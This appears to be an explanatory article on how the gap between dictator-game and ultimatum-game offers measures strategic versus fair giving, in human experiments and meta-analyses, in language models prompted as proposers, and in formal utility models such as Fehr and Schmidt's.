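# Comparing dictator and ultimatum offers to measure strategic fairness in AI agents

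## What are the two games, and why compare their offers?

The ultimatum game and the dictator game are two short experiments in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the division, which leaves both players with nothing, while in the dictator game the stranger has no say. Economists have used the pair since the 1980s to study why people give money away, and in the last few years they have begun to run both games with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They compare the offers because, if offers shrink when refusal is impossible, the extra money in the ultimatum game was presumably meant to prevent a refusal.

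### The rules

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter provides a sum of money, say $10. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide it, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the suggestion. If the proposer offers $3 and the responder accepts, the responder gets $3 and the proposer keeps $7. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The players cannot negotiate or play a second round, and in most experiments they never learn each other's identity.

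The dictator game also starts with $10, but the recipient cannot reject the offer. If the proposer (the "dictator") offers $3, the recipient gets $3 and the proposer keeps $7.

In *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, Güth and Kocher (2013) write *p* for the sum to be divided in the ultimatum game, *x* for the proposer's part and *y* for the responder's, with *x* + *y* = *p*. The responder's answer, δ, is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so the proposer earns δ*x* and the responder earns δ*y*. The dictator game is the same game with δ fixed at 1. Because the sums vary from one experiment to the next, researchers usually express the offer as a share of the total. An offer of $3 out of $10, for example, is 30 percent.

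### What two players who care only about money would do

Game theorists solve the ultimatum game by working backwards from the last move. They assume that both players care only about getting as much money as they can and know this about each other.

1. The responder moves last. Rejection brings nothing, so a responder of this kind accepts any positive offer, even one cent. Only at an offer of exactly zero do the two answers pay the same.
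2. The proposer foresees this. If one cent is enough to secure acceptance, there is no reason to offer two. The proposer offers one cent, or nothing at all if the responder would let even that pass, and keeps the rest.

This outcome is the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best one available at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. EconPort's *Ultimatum Game*, a handbook entry for economics students, describes the game as a common illustration of this backward reasoning.

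Without the requirement about unreached points, Güth and Kocher note, every possible division is an equilibrium. Suppose the responder plans to reject anything under $5. The proposer's best reply is to offer $5, and the plan then costs the responder nothing, because no low offer arrives. But the plan is a bluff. A responder who wants only money would accept $3 if offered it, and a proposer who knows that would ignore the bluff.

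The dictator game needs no such reasoning. A proposer who cares only about money keeps all $10. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say this is why researchers commonly read any offer above zero as a measure of altruism.

So for two players of this kind, the offers in the two games differ by a cent at most, because the responder would never reject a positive offer. The veto raises offers by more than that only if the proposer believes that the responder cares about something besides money.

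### What people did, and why it was hard to interpret

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, trace the ultimatum game to work by the game theorist John Harsanyi in 1961. Güth and Kocher recall that psychologists in the 1970s had asked people to divide rewards and had often seen fair divisions, and that Werner Güth wondered whether the fairness would persist if the other side could respond in even the simplest way. A workshop in September 1977 provided 1,000 German marks for the first experiment, which was reported in Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*.

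The sums were small, at most ten marks, and there were only 21 offers in each round. According to Falk's lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer in the first round was 37 percent of the sum. The most common offer was an equal split, made by 7 of the 21 proposers, and nobody offered one mark or less. When the players returned a week later with some experience, the average fell to 32 percent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

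Twenty-one offers is a small sample, but later experiments have found the same pattern. According to Güth and Kocher, the equal split has remained the most common offer across three decades of experiments, and average offers in the standard game are around 40 to 50 percent. Responders almost always accept such offers, but the acceptance rate drops quickly towards zero for offers below 20 percent. Güth and Kocher regard these rejections as a bigger problem for the theory than the offers. A responder who rejects a positive amount gives up money, and in a game played once, that cannot be a strategy for maximising payoff.

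A proposer who offers half, however, may think that half is fair, or may want to keep as much as possible and have noticed that responders reject low offers. Both motives lead to the same offer, so an experimenter who sees only the offer can't tell them apart.

A worked case in an economics textbook, CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, shows how complete the overlap can be. It uses data that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues collected from, among others, a group of farmers in Kenya. Most of these farmers offered 40 percent or more, which looks generous. However, farmers in the responder's seat were hard to please: only 52 percent of them would accept an offer of 30 percent, against 96 percent for an offer of 40 percent and all of them for an even split. A proposer's expected payoff is the part kept, multiplied by the chance that the responder accepts:

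| Offer | Part kept | Chance of acceptance | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.96 | 58% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.52 | 36% |

A farmer who cared only about money would do best to offer 40 percent, which was also by far the most common offer. Students in the United States, who faced more lenient responders, did best by offering 30 percent, which was also their most common offer. But the ultimatum game alone can't show whether the farmers were calculating or being fair. CORE Econ adds that proposers and responders came from the same community, so the proposers may well have shared the dislike of inequality that made the responders reject offers.

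### Taking the veto away

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler ran into this problem in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* (1986), when they wanted to know whether people behave fairly even when nobody can make them. They began with an ultimatum game over $10 at the University of British Columbia. Average offers in the three groups of students ranged from $4.21 to $4.76, and between 63 and 81 percent of the students offered an equal split. The students also had to mark in advance which offers they would accept, and in every group more than half set their minimum above $1.50. Proposers therefore had good reason to fear rejection, and Kahneman and colleagues note that this fear could explain a fair offer.

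Their next experiment, the first dictator game in economics, removed any reason to fear rejection. Each of 161 psychology students at Cornell University had to divide $20 with an anonymous classmate who could not reject the division. The students could either keep $18 and give $2, or keep $10 and give $10, and 122 of them (76 percent) chose the even division. Kahneman and colleagues considered this stronger evidence of fairness towards strangers than the ultimatum offers.

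The Cornell result is good evidence that some people share without being forced to, but much weaker evidence of how many dollars of an ultimatum offer come from fairness. A student who wanted to give $6 had to choose between a very lopsided split and an even one. Only eight pairs, drawn at random, would receive any money. One also cannot simply subtract the Cornell results from the Canadian ones, because the students, the sum and the options were all different.

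The remedy is to run both games with the same sum, range of possible offers and anonymity, and with instructions as similar as possible. The experimenter then measures how far the offer falls when the responder can't reject it. Suppose two proposers both offer 50 percent in the ultimatum game. One does it because an even split seems right, which is still a reason to offer 50 percent in the dictator game. The other does it only to avoid a rejection, so the offer can drop to zero in the dictator game, where rejection is impossible. Most people presumably have some of each motive and would land in between.

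Jiao and Zhao (2023), in *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior*, say that an ultimatum offer combines a concern for fairness with a fear of retaliation, while a dictator offer leaves out the fear. Robert Forsythe and colleagues turned the comparison into a proper test in 1994, and it has since become the usual way to separate the two motives.

Two numbers express the result. The gap is the difference between the offers, in percentage points:

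*gap = ultimatum offer − dictator offer*

The strategic share is the gap as a fraction of the ultimatum offer:

*strategic share = gap ÷ ultimatum offer*

Suppose proposers offer 45 percent on average in the ultimatum game and 25 percent in the dictator game. The gap is 45 − 25 = 20 percentage points, and the strategic share is 20 ÷ 45, or about 44 percent. On the usual reading, this share of the ultimatum offer is a response to the threat of rejection, and proposers would have given the rest anyway.

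Reporting both the gap and the strategic share helps because the same gap can mean different things. An ultimatum offer of 25 percent and a dictator offer of 5 percent also give a gap of 20 points, but the strategic share is 80 percent, so most of the offer disappears when the veto is removed. The gap can also be zero, when the offers are equal, or negative, when proposers give more to a recipient who cannot refuse than to a responder who can. A negative gap cannot sensibly be read as a fraction of the offer, so only the gap itself is worth reporting.

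### How a language model plays

To run these games with a language model, researchers write the rules into a prompt and ask for an amount. The prompts in *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of behavioural-science tasks for AI models, are typical. A general instruction assigns the model the role of a player in an economics game. The dictator prompt then asks the model to divide $100 with another player, who receives whatever the model decides. The ultimatum prompt uses the same $100, but the responder can accept or reject the offer, and both players earn $0 after a rejection. In both games, the model must give one specific amount in square brackets so that a program can easily extract it.

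Most models choose their words partly at random, so researchers repeat the same prompt many times and average the answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely continuation, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. Araujo and Uhlig took 50 answers for each version of their ultimatum prompt, starting a new conversation each time so that no answer could influence the next. They had begun with 100 but halved the number because the answers varied so little. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave both games to ten models, with 150 repetitions per condition at each model's default temperature. They tested five sums of money and two levels of starting wealth in each game, which makes 3,000 answers per model. Zhang and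 colleagues avoided repetition by computing the average offer directly from the probabilities that a small open model assigned to the possible next pieces of text.

Some answers are unusable because the model refuses to play, explains the game without naming an amount, or names two parts that do not add up to the total. Researchers normally discard these replies. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed 12 published studies that used language models in economic experiments and found that only four reported the proportion of invalid answers.

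Money is the most obvious difference from the human experiments. Human players usually have at least a chance of being paid according to their decisions. Models are not paid, and researchers disagree about whether to pretend that they are. Of the 12 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, four included a hypothetical payment in the prompt, six did not, and two did so for only some tasks. Polachek and colleagues used prompts from an experiment with villagers in India, including the statement that the player will receive all earnings in cash.

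The responder is often imaginary too. Polachek and colleagues tested models only as proposers, so nobody accepted or rejected their offers. A human proposer usually faces a real person who may be annoyed by a low offer and reject it. The models in this study only read about the veto in a few sentences of the prompt, so a gap between their dictator and ultimatum offers could appear only if those sentences changed the number they gave.

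## How large is the gap in people?

When researchers run both games with people, the average ultimatum offer is usually 7 to 18 percentage points higher than the average dictator offer. The gap depends on who plays, whether real money is at stake and how the experimenter sets up the dictator game, so any single number would be a poor benchmark for a language model.

### The fairness hypothesis

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, tested the "fairness hypothesis" that proposers make generous offers only because they want to be fair. If it is true, the distribution of offers should be the same in both games. This is a stricter test than comparing averages. If everyone in one group offers $2.50, while half of another group offers $5 and the rest offer nothing, the averages match but the distributions differ.

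*Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) describes the dictator sessions run by Forsythe and colleagues. Proposers sat in one room and recipients in another, and each person played once with an anonymous partner. According to the instructions, each pair had a provisional $5 and the person in room A could propose how to divide it. Some participants kept their earnings, while others played for imaginary money and received only a fee for turning up, which was $3 according to *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991). Forsythe and colleagues ran the $5 sessions in April and again in September to see whether the results would repeat, and added one $10 round for paid players only.

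With real money, the distributions of dictator and ultimatum offers differed significantly, and proposers kept more for themselves in the dictator game. Doubling the sum did not change this. Hoffman and colleagues quote an earlier version of the paper, in which Forsythe and colleagues concluded that ultimatum offers "cannot be fully explained by a taste for fairness among proposers".

In the $10 dictator game, 79 percent of the paid proposers gave something, although they were free to keep it all. The most common gift was $3, and 20 percent gave half. So the experiment counts against explaining offers by fairness alone or by money alone.

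At least one other laboratory has replicated the ultimatum offers. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the $10 ultimatum game with the same instructions but different students and experimenters, and with everyone in the same room. The offers did not differ significantly from those in the original experiment.

### When the money is imaginary

Paid offers in both games were much the same in April and September, as were unpaid dictator offers, but unpaid ultimatum offers differed between the two months. A gap calculated from the unpaid sessions would therefore depend on the month. Unpaid dictator offers also had a different distribution from paid ones. Language models aren't paid, so the unpaid condition is arguably the closer comparison for them, but this experiment's estimate of the gap is less reliable in that condition.

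*Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025) reports a much larger online dictator experiment, in which 1,195 people in Britain divided £1 with a stranger. A third played for real money, a third had a one-in-ten chance of payment, and a third played hypothetically. Average giving was high, at around 42 percent, and did not differ significantly between the groups. In a replication with £5 and 308 people, those who played for certain payment were more selfish than with £1, while giving in the other two groups barely changed. Hypothetical answers also clustered more tightly around the equal split, although the researchers had expected them to be more scattered because nothing depended on them.

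If imaginary money pulls dictator offers towards half, it leaves less room for a gap between dictator and ultimatum offers. But the participants may not have thought the money was imaginary. In a follow-up survey of 299 people, only about 30 percent of those who read the word "hypothetical" understood that they would receive no payment.

Two studies found clear gaps between the games even when pay did not depend on participants' decisions. *Psychological Traces of China's Socio-Economic Reforms in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (Zhu, Gigerenzer and Huangfu, 2013) reports a pilot in Beijing in which 54 students were paid according to their decisions and another 57 received a flat 20 yuan. The first group offered 49.0 percent in the ultimatum game and 37.8 percent in the dictator game. The flat-fee group offered 46.3 and 35.1 percent, so the gap was 11.2 points in both groups.

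Novakova and Flegr (2013), in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, used a questionnaire to ask 524 biology students in Prague what they would offer. The gap ranged from about 14 to 17.5 points, depending on the sum. People evidently respond to the veto even without money at stake or a real partner.

### Averages across many studies

Each game also has its own large survey of the literature. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers on the ultimatum game and found that proposers offered 40 percent on average and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, covered more than a hundred dictator experiments from 25 years of research and found an average offer of 28.3 percent, which Brañas-Garza and colleagues use as their benchmark. Zhu and colleagues report that 36 percent of the proposers in those experiments gave nothing.

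Subtracting one average from the other gives a gap of 11.7 points, but this has the same flaw as subtracting the Cornell results from the Canadian ones. Dictator offers are very sensitive to experimental conditions. In one experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, proposers put their gift in an unmarked envelope in private, so that even the experimenter could not know who had given what. About two-thirds gave nothing, and only two of 36 gave exactly half. Bolton and colleagues later found no effect of such secrecy in their own experiment and suspected that the wording of the instructions explained much of the variation between studies.

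How researchers code such variants can matter too. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, summarises Zhang and Ortmann's (2014) re-analysis of Engel's data. Most of the results held up, except that Zhang and Ortmann found a significant effect of letting the proposer also take money from the recipient, where Engel had reported none.

A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, deals with part of the problem by putting both games in one database, with nearly the same entry rules for each. The researchers kept only experiments with real money, at least $4 to divide, at least eight possible offers, anonymous players and neutral labels. They dropped studies in which proposers had earned their role or had already played another game. This left 96 average offers from ultimatum games and 144 from dictator games.

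The unadjusted average offers were 41.5 percent in the ultimatum game and 25.3 percent in the dictator game, a gap of 16.2 points. Less precise studies tended to report lower offers, which the researchers took as a sign of publication bias. Correcting for this raised the ultimatum average slightly, to 42.6 percent, and the dictator average more, to 30.6 percent, which narrowed the gap to 12.0 points.

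The samples differed even though the entry rules were similar. The typical dictator study in the database was seven years newer than the typical ultimatum study and came from a richer country, with average income per head of about $33,000 for the dictator observations and $23,000 for the ultimatum ones. Some of the 12- or 16-point gap could therefore come from differences in who was playing. A single experiment like that of Forsythe and colleagues largely avoids this problem, but it is far smaller.

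The gap was larger in more economically developed countries. The researchers estimated what players would offer under typical conditions at the lowest and highest levels of economic development in their data. At the lowest level, the estimates were 42.5 percent in the ultimatum game and 36.5 percent in the dictator game, a gap of 6.0 points that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. At the highest level, they were 38.3 and 20.6 percent, a gap of 17.7 points. With two other measures of development, the share of people with a bank account and the ease of doing business, the gap was about 3 points at the lowest level and 15 to 17 at the highest. Ultimatum offers hardly changed with any of these measures, and the gap was small in poorer countries because people there gave more in the dictator game.

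However, experiments in richer countries more often take place in a laboratory, almost always with students, and the laboratory itself seems to widen the gap. In one version of the analysis, laboratory players offered about 6 points less in the dictator game and 3 points more in the ultimatum game than players in the field. After the researchers allowed for this, dictator offers still fell with development, but the increase in the gap remained statistically significant for only one of the three measures of development, the ease of doing business. It's hard to say how much of the pattern comes from development and how much from testing students in laboratories.

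### The same people in both games

Having each person play both games removes differences between groups more directly, but the first game may influence the second. Someone who plays the ultimatum game first may be more aware that the recipient in the dictator game cannot reject the offer, or may repeat their earlier offer to be consistent. Researchers can balance the order by having half of the participants start with each game.

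Zhu and colleagues did this in their main study, which compared three generations of Chinese citizens. They expected people who had spent more years under Mao to offer more, because official values at that time stressed equal distribution and selflessness. The 248 participants whose ages were known made decisions about 100 yuan, but their pay did not depend on those decisions.

The oldest group, born in 1950 or earlier, offered an average of 53.8 percent in the ultimatum game and 44.0 percent in the dictator game, both unusually high. The article's text gives the gap as 7.8 points, but the averages in its table differ by 9.8. The gap was 7.5 points for people born between 1951 and 1975 and 10.7 for those born later. The explanation based on Mao-era values is less certain than these numbers because the oldest group's dictator offers were not significantly higher than those of the younger groups.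 The study does show that people can freely give away well over a third of the money and still offer more when the other player can reject the offer.

Naulita's (2018) master's thesis at Leiden University, *Fairness in Economic Decision-making*, found a similar gap with a different method. The 100 participants repeatedly chose between a lower and a higher offer out of 20 units of money. On average they gave 7.96 units in the dictator game and 9.77 in the ultimatum game, a difference of 9 percentage points. They chose the lower offer 74 percent of the time when the recipient had no say and 53 percent of the time when a human responder could reject it. The exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because the averages partly depend on which pairs of offers participants saw, and because every participant played the dictator game after the ultimatum game.

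When people play both games, the gap can also be calculated for each person. Sazhin, Wyngaarden and colleagues (2024), in *Trait Reward Sensitivity Modulates Connectivity with the Temporoparietal Junction and Anterior Insula*, used this individual gap to measure strategic behaviour in a brain-imaging study of 54 people. As a group, the participants clearly offered less in the dictator game. The researchers found no significant link between the size of a person's gap and their scores for emotional intelligence, sensitivity to rewards or substance use. It is therefore unclear which personal trait, if any, the gap reflects.

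Children also offer more when the recipient can refuse. Hartley and Fisher (2018), in *Do Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder Share Fairly and Reciprocally?*, report typical adult offers of 40 to 45 percent in the ultimatum game and 20 to 25 percent in the dictator game. They contrast these with an earlier study by Lucas and colleagues, in which children aged four and five offered 47 percent of their stickers in the ultimatum game and 40 percent in the dictator game, a gap of only 7 points. In Hartley and Fisher's own experiment, 15 autistic children and 18 typically developing children divided stickers with a puppet, and both groups gave more when the puppet could refuse.

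Harbaugh, Krause and Liday (2003) ran both games with children and teenagers aged 7 to 18 in *Bargaining by Children*. Bargaining behaviour changed substantially with age, but most of the change appeared to come from preferences about fairness rather than bargaining skill. This suggests that any larger gap among older players is not mainly due to better strategy.

### Larger sums

Higher stakes could widen the gap. Giving away a third of $1,000 costs more than giving away a third of $10, so dictator offers should fall. Ultimatum proposers have a reason to stay generous, because a rejection would lose them much more money. But responders may find it hard to turn down 20 percent of $1,000, and proposers who expect this can safely offer less.

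Raising the stakes has little effect on offers over the range that most experimenters can afford. Forsythe and colleagues saw no change between $5 and $10. Carpenter, Verhoogen and Burks (2005), whose work Novakova and Flegr review, raised the sum from $10 to $100 and found no significant change either. In the joint meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, the amount of money had no significant effect in either game. When Engel looked only at dictator experiments that deliberately varied the sum, he found that proposers kept more as it rose, but according to Novakova and Flegr this effect explained just 3.6 percent of the variation.

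Offers can fall when the stakes are very large. In the ultimatum experiment with Indian villagers that Polachek and colleagues used for their prompts, the share offered fell as the stakes rose a thousandfold. Novakova and Flegr tested an even wider range, with five sums from 20 to 200,000 Czech crowns (roughly $1 to $10,000), but the money was imaginary. Dictator offers fell from 28.3 to 23.3 percent and ultimatum offers from 45.8 to 37.2 percent, so the gap narrowed from 17.5 to 13.9 percentage points.

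Yet the strategic share, the fraction of the offer that depended on the veto, was 38 percent at the smallest sum and 37 percent at the largest. The students became less generous in both games by about the same proportion. Comparing only the gap would have suggested that people become less strategic as stakes rise.

### What to compare a model with

The table sets the main results side by side, with the offers and the strategic share in percent and the gap in percentage points.

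| Players | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Gap | Strategic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint meta-analysis, plain averages | 25.3 | 41.5 | 16.2 | 39 |
| Joint meta-analysis, corrected averages | 30.6 | 42.6 | 12.0 | 28 |
| Estimate for the least developed countries | 36.5 | 42.5 | 6.0 | 14 |
| Estimate for the most developed countries | 20.6 | 38.3 | 17.7 | 46 |
| Beijing students, paid by outcome | 37.8 | 49.0 | 11.2 | 23 |
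| Beijing students, flat fee | 35.1 | 46.3 | 11.2 | 24 |
| Chinese citizens born by 1950 | 44.0 | 53.8 | 9.8 | 18 |
| Chinese citizens born 1951–1975 | 38.5 | 46.0 | 7.5 | 16 |
| Chinese citizens born from 1976 | 35.4 | 46.1 | 10.7 | 23 |
| Czech students, imaginary $1 | 28.3 | 45.8 | 17.5 | 38 |
| Czech students, imaginary $10,000 | 23.3 | 37.2 | 13.9 | 37 |
| Leiden participants, two-option choices | 39.8 | 48.9 | 9.1 | 19 |
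| Children aged four and five | 40.0 | 47.0 | 7.0 | 15 |

The Chinese participants whose pay did not depend on their choices and the Czech students who answered a questionnaire are the closest human comparisons for a model that plays without pay and sees matching prompts for the two games. Their gaps range from 7.5 to 17.5 points, so a model with a gap of 10 points would fall within that range. A model with a gap of 30 would be reacting more strongly to the veto than any group in the table. A gap near zero would be unusual for a group of people, although the estimates for the least developed countries are fairly close to zero.

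Individuals vary more than these averages do. A fifth of the paid proposers in Forsythe and colleagues' $10 dictator game gave half. Many of them would presumably have offered half in the ultimatum game too, and so would have had no gap. But no group in the table averaged close to half in both games. The oldest Chinese participants came nearest, and they still gave about 10 points less in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game.

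## What does the gap measure, in exact terms?

The gap is the difference between two offers, so its meaning depends on how the proposer chooses each one. Economists usually model the proposer as weighing how attractive a division is against how likely the responder is to accept it.

### The proposer's two choices

The total is 1, so an offer *x* of 0.30 means 30 percent, and the proposer keeps 1 − *x*. The proposer's utility, *U*(*x*), is how much the proposer likes the division in which the other player receives *x*. It can reflect money, a dislike of unfairness, or both. The proposer believes the responder will accept *x* with probability *p*(*x*). In this model, a rejection has a utility of 0.

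In the dictator game, the proposer picks the offer that makes *U*(*x*) as large as possible. In the ultimatum game, the proposer picks the offer that maximises

*p*(*x*) × *U*(*x*)

because the proposer enjoys *U*(*x*) only if the responder accepts.

The two expressions differ only in *p*(*x*). The gap therefore depends on what the proposer wants, what they believe about rejection, and whether they use that belief when choosing an amount. A proposer can know that people reject low offers and still not think about it when choosing.

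*Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2008) applies this model to ultimatum offers from a broad sample of the Dutch population. It addresses the economist Charles Manski's warning that choices alone generally don't reveal both preferences and beliefs.

### A worked example

Suppose that, for offers up to one half, the proposer's utility is

*U*(*x*) = (1 − *x*) − (*c*/2)(1/2 − *x*)²

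The first part is the money the proposer keeps. The second is a penalty for departing from an equal split, and *c* sets how much the proposer minds that departure. Because the departure is squared, an offer 20 points short of half carries four times the penalty of one 10 points short. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes a utility function of the same form, which Cappelen and colleagues introduced in 2007 for people who balance their own payoff against what they regard as a fair share.

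Consider the dictator game first. Raising the offer by one cent costs the proposer one cent and reduces the penalty by *c*(1/2 − *x*) cents. In calculus terms, the slope of the utility function is

*U*′(*x*) = −1 + *c*(1/2 − *x*)

The proposer keeps raising the offer until the slope reaches zero, which happens at *x* = 1/2 − 1/*c*. If *c* is 2 or less, even the first cent isn't worth giving, and the proposer offers nothing. So

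*dictator offer* = max(0, 1/2 − 1/*c*)

A purely selfish proposer (*c* = 0) gives nothing, a moderately fair one (*c* = 5) gives 0.30, and a very fair one (*c* = 20) gives 0.45.

For the ultimatum game, suppose all three believe *p*(*x*) = min(1, *x*/0.4). They expect the responder to always reject an offer of zero, accept 0.20 half of the time, and always accept 0.40 or more. The safe offer, which is the smallest offer the proposer believes is almost sure to be accepted, is then 0.40. The table gives *p*(*x*) × *U*(*x*) for several offers.

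| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Selfish (*c* = 0) | Moderately fair (*c* = 5) | Very fair (*c* = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.288 | −0.050 |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.450 | 0.225 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.575 | 0.500 |
| 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.550 | 0.544 | 0.525 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The selfish proposer does best by offering 0.40 in the ultimatum game and gives nothing in the dictator game, so the gap is 40 percentage points. The moderately fair proposer also offers 0.40 in the ultimatum game but gives 0.30 in the dictator game, so the gap is 10 points. The very fair proposer offers 0.45 in both games, so there is no gap.

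The same pattern holds for any value of *c*. Below the safe offer, a higher offer buys a better chance of acceptance, and in this example it never pays to stop short of 0.40. Above the safe offer, acceptance is already certain, so the proposer goes higher only if the fairer division is worth the money. The ultimatum offer is therefore the safe offer or the dictator offer, whichever is larger. Subtracting the dictator offer gives

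*gap* = max(0, *safe offer* − *dictator offer*)

### When the threat no longer binds

In economists' terms, the rejection threat does not bind for the very fair proposer, because it does not change the offer. This proposer knows that the responder would probably reject 10 percent, and would offer more than 45 percent if acceptance required it. But the proposer already wants to give 45 percent, which is more than enough to secure acceptance. So an agent can fully understand the threat, and be ready to act on it, and still have a gap of zero.

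In this example, the gap measures how far a proposer's preferred gift falls short of the smallest offer it believes is safe, not how well it understands the game. A different belief can change the gap even when the proposer's preferences and reasoning stay the same. If the moderately fair proposer thought 0.50 was the smallest safe offer, and the chance of acceptance again rose in a straight line up to that point, the gap would be 20 points. If it thought 0.20 was safe, the gap would disappear, because it already gives 0.30.

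Some human proposers seem to offer more than they need to. Capraro and colleagues report that several researchers have found that ultimatum offers are typically larger than the amounts proposers believed responders would accept. The economist Colin Camerer concluded that some of this generosity is altruistic rather than strategic. In the worked example, a proposer would behave this way only if their dictator offer was already above the safe offer. The threat of rejection must still raise many people's offers, since humans on average offer clearly more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

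The formula is exact only for the belief assumed here. With other beliefs, a proposer may accept a small risk of rejection rather than offer enough to be sure of acceptance. Among the Kenyan farmers in the CORE Econ example, a proposer who cared only about money did best by offering 40 percent, with a slight risk of rejection, rather than the completely safe even split.

More generally, the gap cannot be negative if raising an offer never makes it less likely to be accepted. Any offer below the dictator offer is then no more attractive to the proposer and no more likely to be accepted, so the proposer has no reason to choose it in the ultimatum game.

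A negative gap therefore means something in the model has failed. The proposer may value the same division differently in the two games, or the offers may vary by chance. The assumption about acceptance can also fail for very generous offers. Bellemare and colleagues found that 43 percent of Dutch responders rejected both very low and very high offers. More than 90 percent accepted offers near an equal split, but only just over 55 percent would accept the whole sum. A proposer who wanted to give away most of the money but expected such refusals would have a reason to offer less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

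### Other proposers with no gap

An agent that ignores the veto also has a gap of zero. It maximises *U*(*x*) in both games, whatever it may know about responders. If it is moderately fair, it offers 0.30 in both games and runs a 25 percent risk of rejection that it could have removed by offering 0.40. If it is very fair, it offers 0.45 in both games, as does the very fair proposer who understands the threat. These offers can't distinguish the two very fair agents, so an experimenter would have to change the game so that the threat binds again.

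A selfish proposer who takes the veto into account but expects the responder never to use it has no gap either. For this proposer, *p*(*x*) is 1 at every offer, so the best choice is to offer zero in both games. This is the textbook player, who cares only about money and assumes that the responder does too.

The next table compares these agents, with the offers and the strategic share in percent and the gap in percentage points.

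| Proposer | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Gap | Strategic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, fears rejection | 0 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Moderately fair, fears rejection | 30 | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Very fair, fears rejection | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderately fair, ignores the veto | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Very fair, ignores the veto | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish, expects acceptance | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

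Four of the six agents have a gap of zero, and their offers range from nothing to 45 percent. Reporting only the gap makes the most selfish of these agents look the same as the fairest. If a researcher reports both offers, readers can see that an agent offering nothing in both games is not generous. An agent that offers 30 percent in both games is harder to interpret, because it may be ignoring the veto or may believe that 30 percent is safe from rejection.

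Groups with different kinds of proposers can also have the same average gap. Suppose a quarter of a group are selfish proposers who fear rejection and the rest are very fair. The group's average offers are about 34 percent in the dictator game and 44 percent in the ultimatum game, a gap of 10 points. A group made up entirely of moderately fair proposers has the same average gap, although nobody in the first group has a 10-point gap.

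The strategic share can't replace the offers themselves, and it is unreliable when the ultimatum offer is close to zero. If both offers are zero, the share is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Suppose a proposer with $10 gives nothing in the dictator game and offers one cent in the ultimatum game. The gap is a tenth of a percentage point, but the strategic share is 100 percent, the same as for the selfish proposer who offers 40 percent out of fear of rejection. If this proposer also gave one cent in the dictator game, the share would drop to zero.

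### Fehr and Schmidt's model

The best-known model of this kind is a little simpler than the worked example. The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that people dislike inequality in proportion to its size. A player loses α for each unit by which the other player is ahead, and β for each unit by which the player is ahead of the other. A proposer who offers up to half therefore has the utility

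*U*(*x*) = (1 − *x*) − β(1 − 2*x*)

Until the split is equal, each cent the proposer gives costs them one cent but narrows the difference between the players by two cents, which is worth 2β cents to the proposer. The model therefore predicts a dictator offer of half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if β is below 0.5. If β is exactly 0.5, the proposer is indifferent between all offers from nothing to half.

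In the ultimatum game, a responder accepts an offer below half only if it is at least α/(1 + 2α), which is one third when α is 1. A proposer with β above 0.5 offers half regardless of the risk of rejection, while one with β below 0.5 offers only as much as that risk makes worthwhile.

Fehr and Schmidt chose a rough distribution of types to match the ultimatum results. They assume 30 percent of responders accept anything, 30 percent insist on a quarter, 30 percent insist on a third, and 10 percent insist on four ninths. If proposers know this distribution, the model gives the following offers and gaps.

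| Share of proposers | β | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0% | 33% | 33 points |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0% | 44% | 44 points |
| 40% | 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Average | | 20% | 43% | 23 points |

The slightly fair proposers have a larger gap than the selfish ones. A selfish proposer offers a third, despite a 10 percent chance of rejection, because this brings 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60 on average, against 0.56 for the safe offer of four ninths. With β at 0.25, keeping two thirds is a little less attractive, so the proposer makes the safe offer, which has an expected utility of 0.528 against 0.525 for the risky one. Both types offer zero in the dictator game, so the gap grows from a third to four ninths, and ranking proposers by their gaps would get their selfishness wrong.

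Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data clearly refute the all-or-nothing prediction for dictators, since many give an amount between zero and half. They suggest a curved penalty for being ahead, like the squared one in the worked example, which produces such offers.

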